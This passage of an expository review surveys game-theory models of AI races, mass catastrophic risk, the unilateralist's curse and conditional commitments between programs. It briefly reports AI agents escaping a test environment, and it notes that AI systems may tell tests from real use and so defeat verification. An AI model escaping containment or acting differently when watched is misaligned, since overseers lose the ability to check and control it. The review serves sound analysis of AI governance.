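When the hazard is below 0.5, a firm would race even if its rival could respond immediately. Between 0.5 and 1, the critical lag gets longer as the hazard rises. At 1 or above, secret racing isn't worth the risk even if the rival never finds out and keeps pacing forever.

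More external harm makes pacing slightly more robust here, for the same reason as in the repeated game. At a hazard of 0.9, raising β from 1 to 1.5 lengthens the critical lag from 0.61 to 0.68.

With any positive lag, mutual racing is also an equilibrium, so two firms that each expect the other to race will do so however high the hazard, even far above the upper cutoff. Equilibrium is a weaker requirement here than before, because each firm's strategy only has to be a best reply to the other's from the actual starting point. A high hazard removes the reward for cheating on a pacing arrangement without ensuring that the firms reach one.

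Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest embedding an evaluator in each company, such as METR, an organisation that tests frontier AI models. This would shorten the lag in the model and help most when the hazard is between the cutoffs. However, the model assumes that a capability endangers nobody until the firm deploys it. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, so AI systems can do harm before they are deployed. If they can also cause a disaster at that stage, secret racing puts the defector at risk sooner, which makes it less attractive. But it also endangers the rival before the rival knows there is anything to respond to.

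Better information doesn't always help, either. In Fudenberg and Koh's companion model, where stopping is permanent, faster detection means a firm loses less by waiting until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. If both firms wait for this, neither stops. The outcome depends on how much each firm trusts the other not to be reckless, since a reckless firm never stops. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. A modest improvement in detection can then remove the equilibrium in which firms stop immediately, though it returns once detection is fast enough.

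### What the model leaves out

Safety research advances at a fixed speed in this model, whatever the firms do. Real developers decide how much to spend on it, and nobody knows how much that spending reduces the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which cites Fudenberg and Koh, makes this uncertainty its central problem. In its main scenario, safety research has to make the final AI system about 57 times less dangerous to keep the risk below a monthly ceiling. That would take at least 17 months even if a lab devoted all its computing power to the task, and at least 34 months if the research were half as productive. An error of that size would also matter in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where halving g from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the cutoffs in the example from 0.5 and 1 to 0.75 and 1.5.

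It is also uncertain whether better safety research encourages restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models several labs that each choose a constant share of computing power to devote to making their systems more capable. With three labs racing, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Making safety research 25% more productive would lower that chance to 63% if the labs kept the same speed, but they race faster, so it falls only to 66%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that pace can advance as fast as safety does, so better safety research makes pacing more profitable. Gan's labs have no threshold to follow, so better safety research only makes speed less dangerous for them. Fudenberg and Koh's more optimistic result therefore depends on firms tying their speed to progress in safety.

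Fudenberg and Koh's model also has only two firms. Gan's model suggests that results for two firms may be too optimistic for a larger industry. In it, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four. These figures come from a scenario built on another group's judgments, and they assume that adding a lab doesn't by itself change the industry's total risk at a given speed. Each lab in Gan's model chooses its speed only once and so can't retaliate, which means the model doesn't test whether threats could restrain a larger group.

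Theorists also disagree about how rivals would react if one firm slowed down. In Gan's main scenario, rivals don't respond to a small slowdown by one lab. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down too if one company convincingly commits to being more careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the response depends on which equilibrium the firms are in, and at intermediate risk either equilibrium is possible.

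Finally, the firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. If a firm always counted a disaster as a loss of twice the value of its future profits, perhaps because its leaders also cared about their own lives, it would treat a hazard of 0.45 as if it were 0.9, which would be enough to make pacing possible in the example. A government that counted the losses of everyone outside the industry would give the same hazard even more weight, so it could want the firms to pace when both would rather race.

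## Models with many actors, each able to do great harm

Two firms may race because each has a reason to. With thousands or millions of actors, cooperation can fail even when almost none of them has a reason to defect, because a few defectors may be able to ruin everyone else.

### Easy nukes and worse global warming

Bostrom makes this point with an alternative history. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Making a bomb this way took several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one.

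If Szilard had kept quiet, other physicists would have had the same idea before long. A ban on nuclear physics would have made students wonder why, and some would have worked out the reason. Even if a government had confiscated window panes, pieces of glass would have remained scattered across the landscape. Bostrom thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city.

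He calls such people the *apocalyptic residual*: those who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves. They might want revenge, be deluded, or be curious to see what would happen. Defection is dominant for them, but cooperation is dominant for nearly everyone else, since few people want to blow up a city whatever others are doing. If a billion people could build the bomb and one in ten million used it on a city, a hundred cities would be destroyed even though 99.99999% of those people had cooperated. Retaliation and fines do little to stop people who will accept almost any harm to themselves.

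The more harm each use of a technology does, the harder the technology can be to use and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might well survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, he expects civilisation would probably end within a few years.

His second case is *worse global warming*. He supposes that the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it is, so that the world is heading for 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C. No single person can do much damage, but each benefits from driving, farming or using electricity. For example, suppose each of a million people gains 1 point by polluting and does 10 points of damage, spread evenly over everyone. This is a prisoner's dilemma with a million players. Polluting is dominant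 because each polluter bears only 0.00001 points of the damage they do, but when everyone pollutes, each person ends up with −9 points.

Of the two scenarios, only "worse global warming" is a problem of incentives. It arises only if ordinary people find the rewards for polluting attractive, so a tax on pollution could solve it. "Easy nukes" arises because a dangerous capability has spread too widely. Almost nobody wants to use the bomb in the first place, so making it less attractive achieves little, and a government has to keep the capability away from people or catch them before they use it. AI could create either problem. It might help a lone attacker design a pathogen, or it might make it profitable for thousands of firms to cut corners in ways that individually do little harm.

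### How long a civilisation might last

Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turned the spread of such a capability into a formula. Suppose N people can each end civilisation, and each has the same probability p of doing so in any year, independently of the others. The chance that one person doesn't do it in a given year is 1 − p, so the chance that none of them does it in y years is (1 − p)^(Ny). The median survival time is the value of y at which this chance is one half:

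y = ln 0.5 / [N ln(1 − p)].

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

**median survival ≈ 0.693/(N·p) years.**

In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), Sotos considers 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to end civilisation, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The median time until one of them does so is 0.693/0.003, or 231 years. Adding one more biologist shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists the median is 23 years, and one more shortens it by less than seven hours.

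Sotos concludes that a superintelligence might matter little, since it could be just the 3,001st entity able to end civilisation. This assumes it is no more dangerous than one biologist. He also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, equivalent to about 50,000 biologists. By his formula, it would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. But he argues that a world with 50,000 such people is more likely and closer. "Savant" software would bring that world about. Such software far exceeds people at one or a few tasks, such as predicting how proteins fold, and could help many more people design a pathogen, so AI does most of its damage in this model by raising N.

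The formula's result also depends heavily on the actor most likely to release a plague. Sotos estimates that 2,755 people and families could have afforded an engineered plague if it cost a billion dollars. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of releasing one each year, the median time to a release would be 251 years. If just one of them instead had a 15% chance each year, the median would fall to 4.2 years.

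### Testing the assumptions

Nobody has measured N or p. Sotos counted about 180,000 people who had each written at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He offers the figure as a rough guide to how many people might exploit a dangerous technique if someone discovered it, but writing such articles doesn't mean that a person can end civilisation. If N were 180,000 and p were one in a million, the median would be 3.8 years. Sotos thinks one in a million is probably too low for people who already have the ability, but this is a judgment about human nature. A tenfold error in N or p changes the median tenfold.

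Assuming independence can lead to overestimates or underestimates of how long civilisation will last. Bostrom expects that one attack with an easy nuclear bomb would give other people the idea, which would raise p. Sotos's model leaves out the psychological effects of near misses. Attempts might also cluster, for instance if the safeguards on a widely used AI model failed and many people misused it in the same month. For a given average number of attempts, clustering leaves more years with none, so civilisation is likely to last longer.

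Sotos says that letting p vary around its average would only shorten survival. This is true if p differs between people, but uncertainty about a value of p that they all share lengthens it. Suppose p is the same for all 3,000 biologists and is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 in a million. The average is still one in a million, but median survival rises from 231 years to about 388, because a civilisation with the lower value would probably last a very long time.

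The numbers are also unlikely to stay constant. If N grows at a rate r, a median of M years becomes ln(1 + rM)/r. A median of 231 years would fall to about 86 years if N grew 2% a year, and to about seven if AI doubled N every year.

Better defences would reduce the danger. If they cut N·p by 2% a year, starting from its value for Sotos's 3,000 biologists, civilisation would have an 86% chance of never ending in this way. Sotos doubts that defence can keep up, because microbes can spread before anyone has developed a vaccine and made billions of doses, each new attack may need a different defence, and governments have to decide in time to use the defences they have. These are good reasons to expect defence to lag, but his model goes further and assumes that every attack succeeds. If only one in ten did, the median time before civilisation ends would be about 2,310 years.

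The formula is therefore more useful for comparing policies than for predicting when a catastrophe will happen. For example, halving the number of people with the capability reduces the risk as much as halving the chance that each of them uses it.

### Has one person's destructive power grown?

The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see a data series showing that technology is making it easier for them to do damage with guns, bombs, germs, hacking or any similar means. He quotes Kevin Kelly, who wrote in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who found in 2018 that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles were about equally lethal per dollar, and that heavier weapons needed large support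 teams. Hanson also worries that planning around unlikely extremes could lead to bad policy, since stronger government has extreme risks of its own.

These are fair objections to anyone who claims that history already shows the trend. They say less about AI, which might do some of the work of those support teams. And a quiet record can't tell us much about rare disasters. In Sotos's example with 3,000 biologists, there is a 94% chance that nothing happens in the first 20 years. (A later section covers measurements of what AI adds in biology and hacking.)

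Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is less dismissive. Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become much stronger. Bostrom regards this as an open question. Nielsen contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", according to which technology is extremely unlikely ever to reach such a point. He thinks many technologists assume the friendly world without arguing for it.

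But he also gives reasons for caution about the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nobody can test it in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might ever develop. A technology's destructiveness also depends on its surroundings. Fire is less dangerous with fire brigades and fire-resistant materials, and a pathogen's effects depend on people's immunity. N in Sotos's formula could therefore fall even while more people learned how to make a pathogen.

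Nielsen rejects the argument that if there were an easy way to destroy everything, it would already have happened by chance. Random processes work through the possible arrangements of matter extremely slowly, whereas people who understand chemistry or physics can narrow the search. AI could speed up that search.

### When people mean well but misjudge

Cooperation can fail in much the same way without malice. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of agents who all want what is best for everyone. Any one of them can take a step that affects the whole group. In one example, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one overestimates the benefits and goes ahead.

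Suppose the step has a true value of −1, so that nobody should take it. Each agent sees that value plus a random error, and acts if the result is positive. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each agent has a chance q of about 16% of mistaking the step for a good one. The chance that at least one of N agents takes it is

**1 − (1 − q)^N.**

| Number of agents | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
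|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that somebody acts | 16% | 29% | 50% | 58% | 82% | 97% |

The arithmetic is the same as Sotos's, but the remedy is different. The agents all want the same thing, so if they knew the true value, none of them would act, even without threats. Pooling what they know helps, though in some cases sharing the information is itself the dangerous step. Voting also helps. If five agents act only when a majority approves, the chance of a mistake falls from 58% to about 3%.

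An agent can correct for the curse on its own. If nobody else has acted, the others probably saw something that made them more pessimistic, so the agent should be more cautious. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious in an example where good and bad steps are equally common. An agent with one peer should act only if its estimate of the step's value is above 0.54, and an agent with three peers only if it is above 1.

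A more harmful action can be less likely to be taken, because fewer agents mistake a very bad idea for a good one. If the true value is −2 rather than −1 and the errors stay the same size, the chance that at least one of five agents acts falls from 58% to 11%. But if the errors double as well, the chance stays at 58% and the expected damage doubles. This would happen if AI increased the effects of an action without making them easier to predict. The figures assume that the errors are independent. Agents who relied on the same evidence would tend to be wrong together, so adding more of them would add less risk.

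The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when an action needs everyone to take part, because one actor's mistaken refusal can block something good. Suppose a pause in AI development would benefit the world but needs all five leading developers to join. If each independently has an 84% chance of recognizing that the pause is beneficial, the chance that all five join is only 42%.

One objection is that people who defied their peers have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most others with access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues accept that unilateral action may have been good for humanity overall, perhaps because people used to be too deferential. They also suspect that we remember the successes better than the failures. One failure was Thomas Austin's release of a dozen or two rabbits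 in Australia in 1859. He thought they could do little harm, but they multiplied and became a serious pest.

### When strategies spread because they pay

In *evolutionary* models, actors copy others who are doing better, so a strategy spreads when it pays. They don't need to work out the best reply to anything. A common rule is that an actor compares its payoff with that of someone chosen at random and copies that person with probability

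1/(1 + e^(−β × the other's advantage)),

where β measures how closely actors attend to payoffs. If β is 5 and the other person's payoff is 0.1 higher, the probability is 62%.

LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, use this rule to study whether AI researchers will keep to voluntary ethical guidelines. The researchers work in groups. Each researcher starts with 1 point and gives up c of it by following the guidelines. If too few members of a group follow them, everyone in the group loses a share m of their initial point with probability r, an expected loss of r·m.

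| | Enough cooperate | Too few cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's payoff | 1 − c | 1 − c − r·m |
| Defector's payoff | 1 | 1 − r·m |

Defection isn't dominant, even though a defector does better in both columns, because one researcher's choice can move the whole group from one column to the other. Cooperating is the better choice when the chance of moving the group is greater than c/(r·m).

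Suppose c is 0.1 and r·m is 0.5, so that a researcher does better by cooperating only if the chance of being decisive is above 20%. In groups of four that need two cooperators, that chance is 37.5% when half of all researchers cooperate. In groups of twenty that need ten, it is only 18%, and no other share of cooperators raises it to 20%. Defectors therefore always do better in the large groups, and cooperation dies out apart from occasional experiments. In the groups of four, cooperating is the better choice when between about 8% and 69% of researchers cooperate. A population that starts above 8% settles near 69%, and one that starts below 8% ends up with almost everyone defecting.

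A greater shared loss makes cooperation easier. If r·m rises to 0.9, the required chance falls to 11%, which even groups of twenty can reach. LaCroix and Mohseni show more generally that cooperation in their model does better when the expected loss is higher, and worse when it requires a greater sacrifice or the groups are larger. They therefore recommend aiming guidelines at small groups, such as individual laboratories. That may suit ordinary research norms, where a laboratory that fails mostly harms itself. It wouldn't help with a catastrophe that spread beyond the laboratory, because everyone in the world would then belong to the same group. Behaviour in the model also depends on the *perceived* loss, so researchers who underestimate a danger will defect even if cooperating would leave them better off.

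### Safe and unsafe teams in an AI race

*To regulate or not*, by The Anh Han and three colleagues, applies the same rule of imitation to an AI race. Safe teams pay for precautions in every round and work at speed 1. Unsafe teams pay nothing and work at a higher speed s, but with probability d they lose everything they have gained. Teams share a small profit in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Conditionally safe teams start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

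If the race is short, the prize matters far more than the profits along the way. Count each team's average payoff per round, ignore the small profits, and let mutual safety be worth 1. The payoffs are then

R = 1, S = 0, T = 2s(1 − d) and P = s(1 − d).

A safe team always loses to an unsafe one, so it gets nothing. Han and colleagues show that mutual safety is better for the teams when d is above 1 − 1/s, but that safe conduct spreads only when d is above 1 − 1/(3s). When s is 1.5, their payoffs fit the games used in this reference as follows.

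| Risk of disaster for an unsafe team | Game | Better for the teams | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Deadlock | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 67% | Prisoner's dilemma | Safe | Unsafe |
| 67% to 78% | Stag hunt | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Stag hunt | Safe | Safe |

In the third row, unsafe conduct takes over although it isn't a dominant strategy. At a risk of 70%, a team whose rival is safe gets 1 by being safe and 0.9 by being unsafe, so it has no reason to drop its precautions first. But if its rival is unsafe, it gets 0 by being safe and 0.45 by being unsafe. When half the teams are safe, unsafe teams average 0.675 and safe teams 0.5, so teams increasingly copy the unsafe ones.

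With five teams, unsafe behavior spreads at risks up to 94% and is dominant at risks up to about 87%. A larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team, and one such team is enough to keep all the safe teams from winning the prize.

In a very long race, the profits along the way matter more than the prize, and conditionally safe teams do much better. Suppose each round brings a profit of 4 to share, precautions cost 1, and nobody detects unsafe work. Conditionally safe teams then outcompete unsafe ones when the risk is above 25%, but below 50% the teams would earn more if they were all unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that policymakers should sometimes encourage risk-taking. But they count only what the teams earn, so their conclusion doesn't follow if a disaster would also hurt the public.

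These boundaries assume that every team is equally likely to compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) keeps the short and long races and uses the same boundaries as a baseline for races where connections between teams are uneven. Uneven connections could make a race safer or more dangerous, since a team that many others watch could spread safe or unsafe conduct.

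None of these models shows how cooperation changes as AI steadily increases the harm that each of many actors can do. Han and colleagues come closest, with a variant in which an unsafe team's disaster also destroys a share γ of what its safe rival has earned. This makes almost no difference in a short race, because the safe rival would have earned almost nothing anyway. In a long race, it helps unsafe conduct spread. In the example with no detection, conditionally safe teams start to win at a risk of 25% when γ is 0, but only at 50% when γ is 1.

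That result assumes, oddly, that a team that drops precautions is never harmed by another unsafe team's disaster. If either team's disaster instead ruined both in a short race between two unsafe teams, P would be s(1 − d)² and the other three payoffs would stay the same. With s at 1.5, the teams would be better off with mutual safety at any risk above 18%, instead of 33%, and safe conduct would spread above 71%, instead of 78%. Unsafe conduct would still be dominant between 18% and 67%, because external harm again leaves the temptation gap unchanged.

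## How AI could make cooperation easier to sustain

AI could also make defection less attractive. Better defences would narrow the fear gap, and faster detection would allow earlier retaliation. AI might also let one party show another in advance how it will act, since one program may be able to check another's code, while nobody can read the mind of a person who promises to cooperate.

### Commitments that depend on the other side

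Dafoe and colleagues point out that an unconditional commitment to cooperate doesn't solve a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each party gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. If A is committed to cooperating whatever B does, B gets 4 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. As in the earlier example of two developers, A has to make its cooperation conditional on B's.

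The idea is older than modern AI. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces it to Schelling, who wrote in 1956 about commitments that serve as threats in bargaining, and to Howard, who in 1971 studied games in which one player at a time could make its choice depend on the other's. If both players wait to see what the other does, neither ever moves. Tennenholtz solved this problem in 2004 with *program equilibrium*, in which each player submits a computer program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses.

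The simplest such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player switches to a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If B's program always defects, A gets at most 1 whatever it submits. But A still gets 1 by submitting the matching program, so it loses nothing by offering to cooperate. If A is choosing only between the matching program and one that always defects, the matching program therefore never does worse, and it does better when B submits it too.

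Cooperation is fragile when agents cooperate only with agents running identical code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that an agent written in C++ and one written in Python would then defect against each other. It proposes instead that each agent look for a proof of how the other will behave. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study one such program, which defects unless it finds a proof, no longer than a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it.

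Two copies of this program cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each has to prove that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If there were a short enough proof that both programs cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so the statement it proved would be true. The programs' proof system can prove this link from "provable" to "true", and by Löb's theorem it can then prove that both cooperate, with a proof short enough for both programs to find.

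The outcome depends on which way the burden of proof runs. Duclaux and colleagues also consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. When it plays against the first program, it always cooperates and the first program always defects. A symmetry theorem in the same paper implies that two copies of it defect against each other when the limit on proof length is high. These are results about formal proofs, but an arms agreement that presumed compliance until someone proved a violation would have a similar weakness if violations were hard to prove.

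### Checking what the other side will do

A player could show one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues therefore extend the theory to players who have only partial information about each other's programs. They prove that if each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same but acts differently, the possible outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, leaving aside equilibria in which players choose at random. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players then defect. Partial information, such as which company made a program, helps only if it reveals something about how the program will behave.

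A check doesn't have to be perfect, though. Suppose A's check exposes a disguised defector with probability v, and A defects whenever that happens. The defector gets P if A catches it and T if A doesn't, so B does at least as well by cooperating honestly if

**v ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

With the payoffs above, v has to be at least one third. This is also the minimum discount factor in a repeated game, because a check before the game deters defection in the same way as retaliation afterwards. If more private gain raised T to 10 and P stayed at 1, the check would have to expose 78% of defectors. If external harm lowered P to −2 and T stayed at 4, exposing one in six would be enough. False alarms raise the required detection rate. With the original payoffs, if each player wrongly rejects an honest partner 10% of the time, each has to catch at least 40% of defectors.

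AI systems are hard to check in this way. Duclaux and colleagues observe that tests of a program's behaviour can deter defection only if the program can't tell the tests from the real interaction, and some AI systems may be able to tell the difference. It is also much harder to prove something about a large neural network than about a few lines of code.

Agreements between developers or governments raise another difficulty, because people can change their minds after an inspection. Duclaux and colleagues say that company bylaws or a national constitution could serve as the program, but a board can amend its bylaws and a government may ignore its constitution. Inspectors would probably have to keep monitoring the parties, for example by checking how much computing power they use to train AI.

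Dafoe and colleagues describe some technologies that could help. Trusted hardware and tamper-proof recordings would make a party's reports more credible. Cryptographic methods can let the owner of information permit one narrow use of it and keep the rest private. A developer might then be able to prove that a data centre had stayed below an agreed limit without revealing how its models work, which would remove one reason to refuse inspection. But *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) warns that cryptographic commitment mechanisms have their own security risks. A proof about a declared data centre also wouldn't rule out a secret one elsewhere.

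In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with programs playing a prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased both the cooperation that could last in equilibrium and the cooperation that spread when successful programs multiplied. This result supports the general case for openness, but the experiments didn't test any method of inspecting a laboratory.

Verification becomes harder with more parties. Suppose each of fifty actors cooperates only if its checks on the other 49 find no defection, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, any one actor has a 61% chance of getting no false alarms, and the chance that all fifty get none is practically zero. Sharing one set of checks would help. So would tolerating a few failed checks, though that could let a few real defectors go undetected.

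Conditional commitments can still work in fairly large groups. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a compact in which American states promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, on condition that enough other states make the same promise. But everyone knows who the states are and can read their laws. If nobody has identified an actor, nobody can read its program or inspect its site. Refusing to trade with anonymous parties won't stop one of them from releasing a pathogen.

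### Threats and incompatible demands

A party that can make a binding promise can also make a binding threat. Suppose B's program will cooperate half the time if A's program always cooperates, and will otherwise always defect. A gets an average of 1.5 by giving in and 1 by refusing, so it does best to give in. B then gets an average of 3.5, which is more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

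Transparency doesn't prevent this, because the threat works only if A can read it. If A submits the same program as B, both defect because neither program always cooperates, and each player gets 1. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) notes that earlier work on such games focused on their equilibria and paid little attention to players who fail to settle on the same one. That failure could be a serious problem for AI agents that bargain on behalf of companies or states. If the first to commit gets the better deal, each side has a reason to commit before it understands what the other will accept.

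### Sharing the payoffs

Players could commit to sharing their payoffs instead of committing to an action. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) work out how much they would have to share. Before the game, each of two players agrees to keep a proportion s of its payoff and pass the rest to the other.

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, each player ends up with 3 if both cooperate, whatever s is. A player that defects alone keeps 5s and receives nothing from the other, whose payoff is 0, so it does worse than by cooperating if s is below 60%. If the other player defects, a cooperator receives 5(1 − s) and a defector ends up with 1, so cooperating is better if s is below 80%. Cooperation is therefore dominant when each player keeps less than 60% of its payoff. At exactly 60%, a player is indifferent if the other cooperates.

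If T rises to 10, the limit falls to 30%. Each player then has to give up 70% of its payoff instead of 40%, and has a larger stake in the other's result than in its own. It's doubtful that they should want this agreement, since a lone defection now produces 10 points in total and mutual cooperation only 6. They would do better to let one of them defect and then split the 10 points. For this reason, the game no longer meets Willis and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma. In the two-player dilemmas that do meet it, the limit never falls below 50%.

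Other kinds of leverage have a different effect on the share of payoffs that players must transfer. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, each player can keep up to 75% of its own payoff. One more point of private gain for each defector lowers this limit to 60%, but three more points of external harm raise it to 86%. External harm left both gaps unchanged in the original game, but transfers make each player bear part of the harm it does to the other, so the more harm there is, the smaller the share that has to be transferred.

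Group size also matters, but only for some patterns of harm. The table shows the most that players can keep if each defection brings the defector 1 point. The first two rows come from Willis and colleagues' formulas, and the third applies the same method to a case they don't consider.

| Harm from each defection | 2 players | 5 players | 10 players | 50 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points, spread evenly over all the others | 75% | 43% | 25% | 6% |
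| 3 points, all to one neighbour | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 points to every other player | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

When the harm is spread thinly, each victim has little reason to compensate a defector for cooperating. In the earlier example of a million polluters, who each gained 1 point and did 10 points of damage, people could keep at most about 0.001% of their payoffs. If one defection does the full harm to everyone, this limit doesn't depend on the group's size.

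In theory, then, reward transfer suits catastrophes better than pollution, but Willis and colleagues require a binding contract and a currency that all the players value equally. A company that helped to destroy a city couldn't pay even a seventh of the damage, and nobody can collect from an unidentified culprit. Some players may also not want to sign the contract. In a game of chicken, a player who expects the other to give way would rather keep the whole gain from defecting.

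The idea is more practical when the parties are a few known AI developers, who could hold shares in each other. Each would then gain something from a rival's success, which would reduce what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. Competition authorities might object, and Willis and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation between firms can hurt everyone else.

### AI agents that copy people

Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, ask whether governments could get people to cooperate by regulating the AI agents around them, rather than relying on commitments the parties make themselves. In their game, each member of a group of five can put 1 point into a common pot, which is multiplied by r and divided equally among all five. If r is 3, a contribution adds 3 points to the pot, but the contributor gets back only 0.6. When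 r is between 1 and 5, keeping the point is the dominant strategy, even though all five do better if everyone contributes than if no one does.

Hintze and Adami simulated 1,024 players over 10,000 generations, in which successful strategies were more likely to be passed on. They replaced various proportions of each player's neighbours with AI agents and compared three rules.

Under the first rule, the agents always cooperated. Total cooperation rose because the agents contributed, but players still didn't contribute until r was about 5. A player gets its share of the agents' contributions whether or not it contributes, so these contributions don't affect its choice.

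The second rule let players decide how often the agents around them cooperated. Players set the agents to cooperate but kept defecting themselves. A player gives up nothing when an agent contributes, just as a driver loses no time when someone else's self-driving car waits to let them in.

Under the third rule, the agents copied the player. If half of a player's four neighbours are agents, a contribution now brings two more with it, and the player gets back 3r/5 for its 1 point. In general, if the group has k + 1 members and a proportion ρ of the player's neighbours are agents, contributing pays when

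**r ≥ (k + 1)/(ρk + 1).**

In a group of five, the threshold falls from 5 to 2.5 when a quarter of the neighbours are agents, to about 1.67 when half are, and to 1 when all are. The simulations matched the formula. The agents cooperate if and only if the player does, so they work like a conditional commitment.

Hintze and Adami assume that the agents observe and copy players perfectly. Moderate errors wouldn't ruin the result. If half the neighbours are agents and each does the opposite of what the player does 20% of the time, the threshold is about 2.3. They also assume that every agent in a game copies the same player, which is a bigger problem. In a group of 1,000 where half are agents and all of them copy one player, r needs to be only about 2 for that player to benefit from contributing. But if the other half are players who make their own choices, and each is copied by one agent, a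 contribution brings in just one more and r has to be 500. The rule could therefore help in many small groups but would do little for a single dilemma involving everyone at once.

It is also unclear who would run such agents. In the model, an agent loses nothing by copying, because only the central player's score counts in each game. Real owners would have to supply their agents' contributions, and might prefer agents that quietly defected. A government would then have to check the agents. The agents can copy a player without knowing who it is, but they have to see what it does, so copying doesn't work against people who defect in secret.

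### A fee for working together

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes an intermediary for AI developers. It would find labs with something to offer each other, such as data, computing power or technical discoveries, and arrange the exchange. It would charge a fee and spend the money on *alignment research*, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Participation would be voluntary, since no world government exists to enforce it. (A Pigouvian tax is one that makes people pay for the harm they do to others.)

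The fee is essential because this kind of cooperation can be harmful. Labs that share resources make faster progress and deploy sooner, which leaves less time for safety research. In Kapelko's model, cooperation without the fee increases the expected damage, so it amounts to joint defection against everyone else.

In the model, the chance that a system is safe after τ years of safety research is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is how fast the research progresses. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a disaster would do 1,000 points of damage. After five years, the chance of safety is 39%. If a deal between two labs brings deployment forward by six months, the chance falls to 36% and the expected damage rises by about 31 points. The fee should therefore be about 31 points, so that the labs go ahead only if the deal is worth more to them than the expected damage it adds.

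But the labs must also prefer paying the fee to dealing with each other directly. If the exchange would gain them 50 points and arranging it themselves would cost 20, a fee of 31 would give them a reason to bypass the intermediary. A greater potential disaster requires a higher fee but doesn't raise the cost of a direct deal. Kapelko answers that the intermediary could exclude labs that bypassed it, and that they wouldn't want to lose future deals. This would deter them only if the intermediary offered enough future deals that they couldn't easily arrange without it.

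Collecting 31 points also doesn't guarantee that the money will undo 31 points of harm. The research would have to progress 11% faster to bring the chance of safety back to 39% in four and a half years, and some of it may make AI more capable. Kapelko finds that if too much of the money ends up advancing capabilities, the intermediary is worse than nothing, and arranging more deals doesn't help. In a stricter version of the model, a very large volume of deals is counterproductive if any of the money advances capabilities. The proposal comes from a single-author preprint, and nobody has measured the quantities it depends on.

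Like mutual shareholding, the scheme suits a small group of developers who know each other. Kapelko relies on the labs being few enough that the others would notice if one cheated. National AI programmes could ignore the intermediary, and Kapelko thinks export controls and political rivalry already rule out most deals between the United States and China. Those governments would lose little by being excluded, and an unknown group with no partners would lose nothing.

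## Experiments with people

In the models so far, actors choose whatever gives them the highest payoff, or at least copy others who are doing better. Experimenters can test whether people behave this way by paying them according to how they play and then changing the payoffs. People mostly respond in the predicted direction, but often weakly, and many cooperate when defection would earn them more.

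### A race between two companies

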